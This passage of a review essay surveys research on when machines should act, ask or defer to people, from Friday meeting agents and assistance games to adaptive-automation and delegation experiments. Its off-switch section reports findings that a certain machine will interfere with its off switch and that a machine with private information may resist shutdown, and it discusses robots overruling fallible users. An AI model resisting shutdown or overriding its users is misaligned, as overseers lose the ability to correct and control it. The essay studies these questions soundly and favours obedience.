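where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. A longer strategy has one such term for each stage, minus the price of any delays. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, Friday's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting costs 0.5. Users at their desks took five minutes to answer on average, so asking is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and Friday should ask. Users reached on a handheld device took an hour on average. Asking them is worth 10 − 30 = −20, and Friday should decide alone.

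Friday should take a decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the user's judgement. That may never happen if the chance of a reply is the same every minute and each minute of delay does equal harm. If replies take five minutes on average, the expected further wait after ten minutes of silence is still five minutes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Meetings are different because the harm grows steeply as more people sit idle. Silence is also some evidence that the user has left the desk, which makes a quick reply less likely.

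Postponing to give the user more time to reply helps most when a reply is moderately likely, because the extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues put the value at 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, 42.05 for asking, postponing and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. When the user is away from the department, postponing lowers the value from 31.4 to 28.0. They also prove that no fixed number of postponements is best in every situation.

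The revised Friday planned how to handle each meeting using a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when each one changes the odds of what happens next. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could add rules, and some users forbade it to move meetings into the lunch hour or to decide without them while they were at their desks. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to Scerri and colleagues, the serious mistakes never recurred, and the remaining errors were mostly Friday asking questions a few minutes too early.

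This is encouraging, but the developers tested the system on their own group and report no error rate for either version. Some users also adapted to Friday and began arriving early in case it treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Friday is still adaptive automation, but the users' rules set some limits in advance, which brings it closer to a cooperative assistant.

### When only the user knows the goal

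Friday's developers had to write down what a meeting was worth, but in an assistance game nobody has to tell the machine the payoff. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant share a single payoff that only the person knows. In a programming job, for example, the payoff might depend on a set of tests that the finished code should pass. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

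A person's actions therefore both do part of the work and provide information. How much they reveal depends on what the person would have done otherwise, so the assistant in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) needs a full model of how the person acts. If someone packing a kitchen leaves a mug on the shelf, a robot can infer that the mug should stay, but only if the person would normally have packed it.

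Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds. *AssistanceZero* handled about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the building game Minecraft, so the number of goals is no longer a decisive objection to the approach. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows a remaining limit for assistants that see only the person's actions over many interactions. It gives efficient methods that guarantee, in the long run, about 63% of the reward from the best joint plan, and proves that guaranteeing more is computationally intractable. An assistant that could also ask questions would face a different problem.

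Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same idea to work out when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or veto it, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. Say an AI agent wants to delete a batch of old records. It thinks this is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8, and −20 with probability 0.2 because somebody still needs them. Acting at once is worth

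0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A faultless user would allow the deletion in the good case and veto it in the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless person never lowers the expected payoff, and that it raises the payoff whenever the machine considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. A machine that is certain of the outcome gains nothing by waiting. Uncertainty about what the user wants gives the machine a reason not to disable its off switch, even if nobody has programmed it to obey.

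### What changes when users make mistakes

Users do make mistakes, and the argument weakens as they make more of them. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e in both cases, vetoing a useful deletion or allowing a harmful one. Waiting is now worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

The value of asking falls to 4, the same as the value of acting at once, when e is one third. If the user is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

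The limit of one third depends on both kinds of mistake being equally common. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err less when more is at stake. Under one setting of their formula, the user vetoes 27% of the useful deletions and allows 12% of the harmful ones. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting is worth. Their game also leaves out the user's time. If the time spent checking reduced the value of waiting by more than 4, checking would not be worthwhile even with a faultless user.

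*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that receives a series of orders from a fallible person. The robot can either follow each order or act on its own estimate of what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives a poor order and the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on the best estimate is never worse on average than obeying every order, and eventually does better. The gain is largest with the most error-prone people, but it arrives more slowly because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want. Obeying every order is best only if the person is perfectly rational.

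That argument for letting machines overrule people depends on a correct model. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot will treat sensible orders as mistakes. For instance, a car whose model includes only time and fuel would treat a carsick passenger's request for a straighter, slower road as a mistake. Milli and colleagues find that such a robot disobeys too often and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features errs towards obedience and still does better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now, which seems right given how little a machine usually knows about its user.

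A machine can also be too uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the machine's uncertainty and the user's rationality. A machine has little reason to defer if it is too certain and expects its user to be irrational, but a machine that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of imperfectly rational people, that a machine without any uncertainty will interfere with its off switch.

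*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that a machine with private information may resist being switched off even if it shares the user's goals. In the deletion example, an agent that has read usage logs the user has never seen might reasonably put the user's error rate, e, above one third. But the agent can lower that rate by showing the user the logs before asking. An exchange like this has an advantage over a bare request for permission because it can improve the user's judgement, on which the veto depends. It also guards against an agent that underrates its user, since the agent estimates e itself.

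### Bargaining before a deadline

In the off-switch game, the person makes the final decision whenever the machine asks. In his Karlsruhe dissertation, Rothfuß instead gives the person and the machine equal rights. He argues that fixed leadership wastes information, because whoever leads can ignore what only the other side knows. His models assume that neither side is consistently the better judge and that both prefer some agreement to none. He also keeps the number of options small, because people can attend to only about four at once.

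Under the concession model, for example, a driver and a car might have ten seconds to agree on a route. The driver values turning left at 1, going straight on at 0.7 and turning right at 0.2. The car, which has traffic data, values turning right at 1, going straight on at 0.6 and turning left at 0.1. Each steadily lowers its minimum acceptable value from 1 to 0 over the ten seconds. After three seconds, the driver's minimum is 0.7, so the driver offers to go straight on. The car's minimum is also 0.7, but it values going straight on at only 0.6, so it declines. A second later, its minimum has dropped to 0.6 and it accepts.

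Either side may make an offer at any time, but neither may withdraw one. The car uses the timing of the driver's offers to estimate how quickly the driver is conceding, and can adjust its own concessions to match. It has very little data for this estimate, because people make few offers in ten seconds.

The person and the machine have equal rights only until the deadline. In the concession model, the machine is designed to give in if no agreement is in sight, so the person has more authority. In Rothfuß's other model, the war of attrition, the machine may hold out, which gives it the final advantage. The concession model therefore better suits a designer who wants people to keep control in an emergency.

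Rothfuß tested these ideas with people in two simulators. In the first test, run with researchers in Birmingham, participants guided a search-and-rescue robot that could drive itself or take direct commands. To create reasons to disagree about who should drive, the simulation degraded the robot's laser scanner with artificial noise for 15 seconds, made participants add three-digit numbers for another 15, and placed victims away from the robot's planned route. Each participant drove once with software that negotiated changes of control and once with an existing system in which either side could switch control without negotiating. In the second test, participants and an automated car chose manoeuvres in a grid of city streets. This test compared the two negotiating designs with designs in which either the human or the car always led.

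He reports that the negotiating designs significantly outperformed the existing ones on joint performance, and that participants preferred them. This is direct evidence for negotiation, though it comes from simulators where nobody could get hurt. The robot test used the basic concession model without the adaptive part, so it doesn't support the idea that a machine should adjust to each user's style of bargaining, which I'd be wary of anyway.

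If a car has learned that a driver gives way easily, the driver will lose more of these exchanges, even when the driver has the better view of the road.

### Several agents and one person

All the models discussed so far pair one machine with one person. People who use AI agents often run several at once, and must then divide their attention among the agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

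In this model, each agent lacks one piece of information. The agent can search records for that information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. An agent that has asked can keep searching, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer first. Delays, searches, notifications and answers each carry a penalty, and a central controller tries to keep the total low.

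Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask a person sooner, because the agent can work while it waits. Suppose the records hold the answer with probability 0.5, one search shows whether they do, and the person is available half the time. A search carries a penalty of 0.1, and a notification, an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with a unit of other work should ask at once, even though this raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it wastes its user's time.

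The order in which the person should answer also depends on everything else in the queue. Suppose the person is always available and three tasks are waiting:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If task C is also waiting, the person should start with B, for 7.36 rather than 7.65, because A will probably be resolved without the person's help, leaving them free for C. No score based on one task alone can produce both orders, so agents that each apply Horvitz's rule separately will sometimes ask in the wrong order.

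Wang and colleagues' own policy assigns each pair of tasks a penalty for having to share the person. If two tasks can only wait for an answer, delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty for sharing is 2. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's total penalty was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It was 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, one of which was always to ask.

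They also tried it with language-model agents that chose suppliers for purchases. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the policy saved 11% on average compared with one that ignored the competition for attention, though the savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When searching was still expensive but the person was always available, it saved nothing. The "person" was a script that always gave the right answer, so the trial tested how the policy scheduled questions, not how real people cope with them.

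### What the models take for granted

Each calculation needs payoffs, and small errors in them can reverse the decision. With the values used above for Horvitz's rule, a machine that is 96% sure should act, because acting is worth 0.84 and asking is worth 0.79. If an unwanted action has a payoff of −10 instead of −3, acting is worth only 0.56 and the machine should ask. Assistance games let the machine begin without knowing the payoff, but they still assume that the person has a definite goal and that the machine includes it among the goals it considers.

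The models also rely on honest and accurate reports. Scerri and colleagues assume that a user who promises to arrive 15 minutes late will do so. Electric Elves filled presentation slots by auction, and each user's Friday agent bid according to whether the user was able and willing to speak. A user who wanted to avoid a talk could have claimed to be unable to give it. In bargaining, either side can gain by exaggerating how much it would lose by giving way. People may also misjudge their own competence, and researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on dividing tasks.

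Finally, the machine needs a sound estimate of its own competence. If it is 96% sure but right only 80% of the time, under Horvitz's rule it will act, which is worth 0.2, when asking would be worth 0.76. The first version of Friday failed in much this way when it applied rules based on a few examples to meetings they did not fit. Its developers could supply better estimates for the second version because it made only four kinds of decision. A general-purpose AI agent has to judge its own chances of success because it faces tasks for which nobody has estimated them in advance. In Wang and colleagues' trial, the agents recognised all 91 searches that had found the answer and rejected all 276 that had not, but the documents were designed to make the difference clear.

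## Experiments on who should change the division of work

A machine can use a formal model to decide when to hand over a task only if it has good estimates of its own ability and the user's. Most of the machines that psychologists have tested with people instead measure something, such as workload, and shift part of the task when the measurement crosses a threshold. This is the usual form of adaptive automation, and researchers have compared it with adaptable automation, in which the person makes the shift. In both, one party changes the division of work alone, so the experiments test negotiated sharing only indirectly, by showing what goes wrong when either side decides without the other.

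### Sensing, switching and switching back

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes adaptive automation as a loop. Sensors collect data on the person, the machine, the task and the surroundings. Software uses the data to assess the situation, for example to judge that the person's workload is high. Another part of the software chooses a change, such as taking over the less important tasks, and reverses it once the person has finished the urgent task. Designers have given the reversal less thought than the initial change, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

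Five kinds of trigger can start a change:

| Source of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | A pilot presses a button, or sensors detect high workload |
| Machine | A car reaches a certain speed |
| Surroundings | A military aircraft detects an enemy radar |
| Task | An airliner begins its landing, and minor warnings go silent |
| Time or place | An aircraft comes within ten miles of the point where it starts its descent |

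The scheme also covers adaptable automation, because its first row includes a direct request from the person. A change can affect who does a task, when it is done, how the person and machine exchange information, or what information the machine presents. A message system for soldiers combined several of these changes. When it detected high workload, it took over sorting messages, changed their order, and held them until the soldier asked for them.

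Some of the best-known experiments use brain activity as the trigger. Electrodes on the scalp measure electrical power in three frequency bands, theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 22 Hz), and software calculates

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The engagement score ranges from about 2 to 20, and a higher score means that the person is more engaged. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues first recorded each person's average score over 20 minutes of practice. To keep engagement steady, the system then gave one task to the person when the score fell below that average and to the computer when it rose above it.

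The index covers the last 20 seconds and updates every two seconds, so each update replaces only a tenth of the data. If a driver suddenly becomes much busier and the threshold lies halfway between the old level and the new one, the index takes about ten seconds to reach the threshold. By then the truck on the slip road has merged. Brain activity is therefore a suitable trigger for slow changes such as fatigue, but for sudden ones a car needs to respond to an event in the traffic, such as the truck's wheels crossing the line.

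The threshold also has to fit the person. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that skill and training raise the amount of work someone can handle and fatigue lowers it. A load that bores one operator may therefore overwhelm another. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Wilson and Russell (2007) used physiological measures of workload and found more potential benefit in automation fitted to the individual than in automation based on group averages. Even then, the measurements are imperfect. Feigh and colleagues cite models that predicted whether a person could be interrupted and agreed with people's own reports 78% of the time.

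Even an accurate measurement doesn't determine what the machine should do. *Adaptive automation* (2018), a study of visually distracted drivers, describes a common idea that when a person supervising automation stops paying attention, the machine can re-engage them by handing back some or all of the control. This could be dangerous for a driver who has looked down at a phone, because the car would make the driver responsible for steering when they were least able to do it.

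### Does it matter when the machine switches?

Bainbridge warned about operators who lose track of the situation. In a meta-analysis cited in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Onnasch and colleagues found support for this warning. More automation improved routine performance, but it made people perform worse when the automation failed. Designers of adaptive automation hope to avoid this problem by handing work back to people from time to time.

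Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested a temporary return to manual control in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automated system that looked after the engines. Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then gave it back. Bailey and colleagues cite the experiment to support the idea that reallocating a task can improve monitoring that has slackened. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, likewise reports that people detected critical changes more reliably when the automation gave them work at intervals than when it stayed at a high level throughout.

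The whole group got those ten minutes at the same time, so nothing about the individual triggered them. It is therefore unclear whether the sensing in adaptive automation contributes anything, or whether people benefit simply from having a change.

In experiments for the US Air Force, one person supervised several simulated drones, assigning them tasks, changing their routes and analysing their images. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that people did better on the image task and on other tasks when the software adjusted the automation of the image task to their performance than when it kept the level constant. People also preferred the adaptive automation.

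However, the software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. A high level of automation supports performance, which made the criterion for lowering the level hard to meet. Measuring only results doesn't show how well the person would do without the machine's help. The researchers then made it easier for the software to lower the level than to raise it. This kept people at lower levels of automation, and they were still faster and more accurate at the image task than with a constant level.

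Finally, in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, the team (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared a group whose level of automation changed with performance with a group whose level changed as time passed. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference, but it gives no sign that adjusting automation to performance helped.

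The first of two experiments by Bailey and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They analysed data from 36 students who used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. The computer switched only the joystick task on and off. For half of the students, their own brain activity controlled the switching. Each of the others received a copy of another student's schedule, so they got as much help, but at times unrelated to their own state. The groups did not differ significantly in performance or workload. Only students whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about automation seemed to benefit from having the switching matched to their own brain activity. They remembered fewer instrument readings than less complacent students when they had a copied schedule,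 but about as many when they had their own.

Earlier studies of the brain trigger had found better tracking. But Bailey and colleagues explain that some of these studies compared a system designed to steady engagement with one designed to drive it to extremes. Outperforming such a weak alternative doesn't show that the system is better than a simple timetable.

If a timetable works about as well, a person and a machine could agree on one in advance. For example, a driver might arrange to steer for ten minutes in every hour. The car would need no electrodes, and the driver would know when each handover was coming.

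Changes of this kind also have drawbacks. In another of the drone experiments, people first assigned new tasks to the drones and then changed their routes. They finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, people seemed to lose track of which level applied to which task. A cooperative assistant could cause the same problems, because negotiating each part of a task separately can easily leave the parts with different levels of automation.

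Laboratory automation also fails far more often than most real equipment, because researchers need to observe enough failures within an hour. In the second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, the automatic system missed either 35% or 10% of the faults on the gauges. Participants caught 91% of the faults that the less reliable version missed, but only 80% of those that the more reliable version missed. A system that misses one fault in ten thousand would probably get even less attention. Researchers can use these experiments to show that reliability makes people less watchful, but not to predict how a person will react to the first failure in five years.

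### When the person decides

The second experiment tested adaptable automation on another 36 students. Half of them could press the space bar to have the computer take over the joystick task for ten seconds. For each of the others, the computer took over at the times one student in the first group had chosen. The students who chose for themselves rated their workload at 73.5 on average, compared with 60.5 for the others, and their error score for the fuel tanks was about 43% higher.

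Both groups got the same help at the same times, so the difference between them measures the burden of being in charge of it. Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time, or roughly six key presses in a 15-minute trial. Six presses take little work, so the burden presumably came from having to keep judging whether to press the key.

Students who pressed more often also tracked the target less well. Bailey and colleagues take this as a further sign of distraction, but students may have asked for help more often because they were struggling with the joystick. The ten-second limit also caused problems for anyone who wanted a longer break, and Bailey and colleagues accept that a different limit, or none, might have suited people better.

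They then compared the two experiments. Students with the brain-triggered system reported a workload of 58.6, about 20% lower than the 73.5 reported by students with the space bar. No measure of performance differed significantly. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the two groups of students came from different experiments.

It also doesn't show that the two systems perform equally well. With 18 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly one standard deviation, which is large. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations would require about 130 people in each group. Very few simulator studies are that big, so "no significant difference" in this field often means that the study was too small to detect one.

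Ruff and Calhoun describe a comparison in which the same people supervised drones under both arrangements. When people could set the level of automation themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task, perhaps because choosing the level kept them alert. They were also slightly slower at analysing images, which fits the drawback that Bailey and colleagues found. Their choices partly reflected personality. Highly extraverted participants chose a level at which the software acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted ones preferred a level at which it waited for consent. The right level should depend on the task, so this is some evidence against the view that people know best how much help they need.

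Stress seems to affect the results. Johnson reports that Sauer and colleagues found in 2012 and 2013 that people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. Automation that responded to people's performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with automation that they controlled or that responded to events. No arrangement clearly led to better performance on the main task, at least when stress was low.

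This workload result looks like the opposite of what Bailey and colleagues found, but the triggers differed. Their machine responded to brain activity, whereas Sauer's took over when people did badly. Johnson suggests that people may worry about a machine taking over when they falter. A driver would probably have a similar worry about a car that took the wheel after each small steering error.

Choosing the level of automation can still be too much for someone who is already overloaded. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), makes this point about pilots, who have to carry out an extra sequence of actions to change the automation when they are already busy. The amount of extra work depends partly on how much a single instruction covers. Ruff and Calhoun's team built an interface in which a drone operator can start a series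 of automated tasks with a spoken command, or set a drone's route by bending a line on the map. Drawing a route typically took less than a minute, and the team estimates that it saves about 90% of the attention needed to fly the route by hand. Nineteen drone operators rated the approach favourably, but the test covered usability, not safety.

Frequent proposals from the machine can be just as tiring. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes work by Cummings and colleagues in which people supervised a group of unmanned vehicles with a planner that revised its plans at three rates. Rapid replanning could raise workload so much that the system performed worse. A cooperative assistant that reopened the division of work every few seconds would have the same effect.

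### Who allocates the aircraft?

In the French air traffic control experiment, controllers did best when the software decided which conflicts it would take. Millot and Vanderhaegen break the results down into two steps:

| | No software | Controllers allocate | Software allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their conflicts that controllers detected | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Share of detected conflicts that they handled correctly | 83% | 88% | 95% |

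Controllers detected conflicts equally well whether they or the software allocated them. Letting the software allocate conflicts helped only with the second step, working out and sending the right instruction to the aircraft, perhaps because controllers who also had to allocate conflicts had less time for it.

The controllers and the software together also resolved the most conflicts when the software allocated them, so an easier selection of conflicts probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Aircraft used less fuel with either kind of help than with none. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since Millot and Vanderhaegen don't mention varying the order of the three conditions.

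The software was also unusually well placed to decide which tasks to take with little advice, because its limits were simple and it could resolve only conflicts that involved two aircraft. Few machines outside a laboratory have such simple limits, and where the limits are unclear, the person may have information that the allocator lacks.

### What newer work adds

Johnson's 2025 paper combines 35 studies published since 2000. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. Triggers worked best when they responded to the person's state and worst when they responded to performance. These results support the older ones, but the numbers are rough. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side, although the underlying studies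 must have differed in number and precision. Almost no study examined skills, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards.

The paper also counts a change as adaptive whether the machine or the person started it, so its averages can't show who should decide. Johnson relies on the experiments by Sauer and colleagues to answer that question. She recommends a compromise in which the machine offers to step in and the person can quickly overrule it. This is close to a cooperative assistant, but she gives no separate figures for studies that tried it.

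Giving people a choice doesn't always help, either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied how much an automated adviser should reveal about its reasoning. People used the advice more accurately when the adviser revealed more, but letting them choose how much it revealed did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. So a cooperative assistant may do better to negotiate only over matters on which the person has information that the machine lacks.

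### Measuring a clash at the steering wheel

In most of these experiments, each part of the task belonged to one party at a time. With a lane-keeping system that turns the wheel, driver and car steer together and can push against each other. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, found a way to measure this. For the driver and the system separately, they multiply the turning force (torque) on the wheel by the speed at which the car is moving sideways:

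contribution = torque × sideways speed

The contribution is positive if the car is moving the way that party is pushing, and negative if it is moving the other way. Averaged over a short recent period, the two contributions show who has the initiative and whether both want the same thing:

| | Driver's contribution positive | Driver's contribution negative |
|---|---|---|
| **System's contribution positive** | Driver leads, system helps | System leads, driver follows or resists |
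| **System's contribution negative** | Driver leads, system resists | Neither is actively steering |

In practice, the dividing lines lie slightly below zero so that sensor noise doesn't register as a clash. Suppose a driver pulls the wheel right with a torque of 2 newton metres to overtake, the lane-keeping system pulls left with 1 newton metre, and the car moves right at 0.4 metres per second. The driver's contribution is 0.8 and the system's is −0.4, so the driver is leading and the system is resisting.

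In the top right cell, the measure can't distinguish a driver who is content to let the system steer from one who is resisting it but being overpowered. The overpowered driver most needs the system to give way. Telling the two apart would require measuring the torque that the driver's muscles produce, but the sensor registers only the torque between the hands and the wheel.

Nishimura and colleagues used the measure to make the system yield when the driver was leading. The system's assistance keeps weakening while it resists the driver. Once the assistance falls to 30% of its normal strength, the system starts aiming for the next lane. This resembles a negotiation at Hoc's level of action, entirely through the wheel. But the driver has to start it by pushing against the car, and the only confirmation is a change in how the wheel feels.

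Five men aged 22 or 23 tried the system in each of two simulated scenarios, on a straight road at 60 km/h. Their typical distance from the centre of the lane fell from about 34 cm without assistance to 22 cm in one scenario and 19 cm in the other. A simpler system, which changed its target when the car was less than 1.5 seconds from crossing the line, reduced it to 11 cm and 19 cm. Its steering force changed more abruptly, which could be a problem if a driver began to change lanes and then decided not to.

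Neither system removed the clash completely. In the scenario with longer overtaking manoeuvres, drivers' peak torque averaged 1.8 newton metres without assistance, 2.3 with the yielding system and 2.2 with the simpler one. With five drivers, these differences could easily be due to chance. Nishimura and colleagues claim only that some people can use their system effectively. They left out curves and did not test how sensor noise might cause errors in classifying the clash, so the four states would be harder to tell apart on a real road.

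## Experiments on dividing tasks by competence and resources

A person and a machine may change who does what because of workload, or because one of them has more of the skill or resources that part of the task needs. A division based on skill or resources can go wrong if it rests on a wrong estimate of what either can do, or if settling it takes more time and attention than it saves. Researchers have measured both problems, and the results are less favourable to negotiation than one might expect.

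### Knowing one's own limits

People can give an AI the parts of a task they think it would do better or faster, which *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) calls human delegation. This works only if they judge both their own abilities and the AI's accurately.

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked people to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from a list of ten labels for each. The image classifier GoogLeNet got 77 right on its own, and people working alone averaged about 72. Another group could pass any photograph to GoogLeNet. They knew how accurate it was, and they earned five cents for each correct answer, whether they or GoogLeNet gave it. They averaged 74, which was not significantly better than people working alone and was worse than GoogLeNet alone.

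The researchers then had the classifier pass photographs to people. The classifier gives each answer a score that estimates its chance of being right. If its best answer scored below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the person answered instead. These pairs averaged 87 correct answers, and only 3 of the 146 did worse than the classifier alone.

An example with invented numbers shows where such a gain comes from. Suppose the AI alone would get 77 of 100 photographs right. It keeps 70, of which it gets 67 right, and passes on 30, of which it would have got only 10 right. If the person gets 20 of those 30 right, the pair scores 87. If the AI instead passes on 30 photographs at random, it gets about 54 of its 70 right and the person gets about 21 of the other 30, so the pair scores about 75, less than the AI alone. The partners are equally skilled in both cases, but in the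 first the AI can tell which photographs it is likely to get wrong.

People were worst at choosing which photographs to pass on when the photographs were hard, which is where the choice mattered most. Among photographs that at least 70% of people could label, they passed on more of the harder ones, as they should. Among the 41 photographs below that threshold, they passed on about 18%, regardless of difficulty.

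In a second experiment, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to keep only the photographs they rated 4 and pass the rest to the AI. For another group, the software enforced this rule. People who got the advice passed on far more photographs, so reluctance to use the AI was not the main problem. But enforcing the rule raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over letting people choose freely, so the group under the enforced rule was about as accurate as the AI alone.

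Fügener and colleagues blame people's poor self-knowledge. A second reason is probably that people and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. If their errors were unrelated, they would have failed together on about 6.5% of the photographs (23% of 28.4%), but they did so on about 10%. Passing a hard photograph to the AI therefore helps less than the AI's average accuracy suggests. But the AI faced the same overlap when it delegated and still came within three points of the best score any division could have reached, so poor self-knowledge looks like the larger factor.

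The experiment's design favoured the AI in some respects. The researchers formed the AI-led pairs afterwards, using answers from people who had labelled all 100 photographs. Someone who received only the difficult photographs the AI passed on, all day, might do worse. The classifier had also trained on the database the photographs came from, so its scores were unusually reliable.

One party did all the allocating in both arrangements, so neither was a negotiation, but the result matters for any negotiation that begins with the two sides comparing their abilities. In the kitchen move, the robot should use past results, if it has them, to judge how well the person picks out mugs. It should ask the person about things people do know, such as which mugs have sentimental value.

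Gombolay and colleagues (2015) similarly found that, in teams that included a robot, the robot allocated the work better than people did, and people preferred to let it do so. When people allocated the work themselves, they tended to take a disproportionate share if their teammate was a robot. However, scheduling is mostly calculation, and a robot has less of an advantage when the person has information that the schedule depends on.

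### The price of asking

Even two parties who know their abilities have to spend time settling who does what. In the simulation in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016), a person and a software agent ran neighbouring hospitals, each assigning patients and staff to rooms. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, and halfway through this reversed, so the two could treat more patients by lending each other staff.

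Chiou compared two ways of lending staff. In negotiated exchange, one side requested staff and the other accepted or refused. In reciprocal exchange, either side could send staff without a request or a promise of getting some back. The two hospitals together treated an average of 32.6 patients with negotiated exchange and 36.0, about 10% more, with reciprocal exchange.

A plausible explanation is that people had to ask for help just when they were busiest. The agent's requests also covered part of the control panel. With reciprocal exchange, the agent sent staff during the rush without being asked. Participants then sent staff to the agent in their quiet period without being prompted, so removing the negotiation didn't make them selfish.

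It is hard to say how much of the 10% gain came from the form of exchange alone. Chiou points out that the task and the screen also changed between the two studies, and that the agent decided faster in the second. The participants were different too.

Unrequested help also created extra work. One version of the agent sent staff with little regard for what the person needed. Participants returned 13% to 18% more staff than they received from it, compared with 5% to 6% more for an agent that chose more carefully. They returned many of these staff during their own busy period, when they should have been keeping them. The extra returns did not lead to higher joint scores.

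The two hospitals could also agree before the rush that whichever is quiet will send any nurse it doesn't need, and name the kinds of staff that each runs short of. This would be almost as fast as reciprocal exchange and would avoid many of the useless gifts. Chiou did not test such an agreement, but air traffic controllers and fighter crews make similar ones in their quiet moments.

### Questions that nobody answers

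Salikutluk and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, counted how often people answered when a robot asked them something. Their 50 participants played a computer game in which a person and a robot process deliveries to an office. Only the person can pick up documents, while the labels for them can be picked up only by the robot. Both can sort books, and one of them has to answer the doorbell in time or they lose the delivery. The pair earns five points for each book or finished folder and one for each piece of rubbish.

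Four versions of the robot had a fixed level of autonomy, and a fifth switched between levels. Ten people played with each version, in three trials of eight minutes:

| Robot's autonomy | What it did when its own work needed to change | Mean score | Messages per trial | Share that people answered or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stopped or carried on regardless | 206 | 0 | – |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 | 73 | 27% |
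| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited | 203 | 38 | 66% |
| High | Acted and informed the person | 211 | 5 | 15% |
| Switching | Chose among these | 220 | 21 | 42% |

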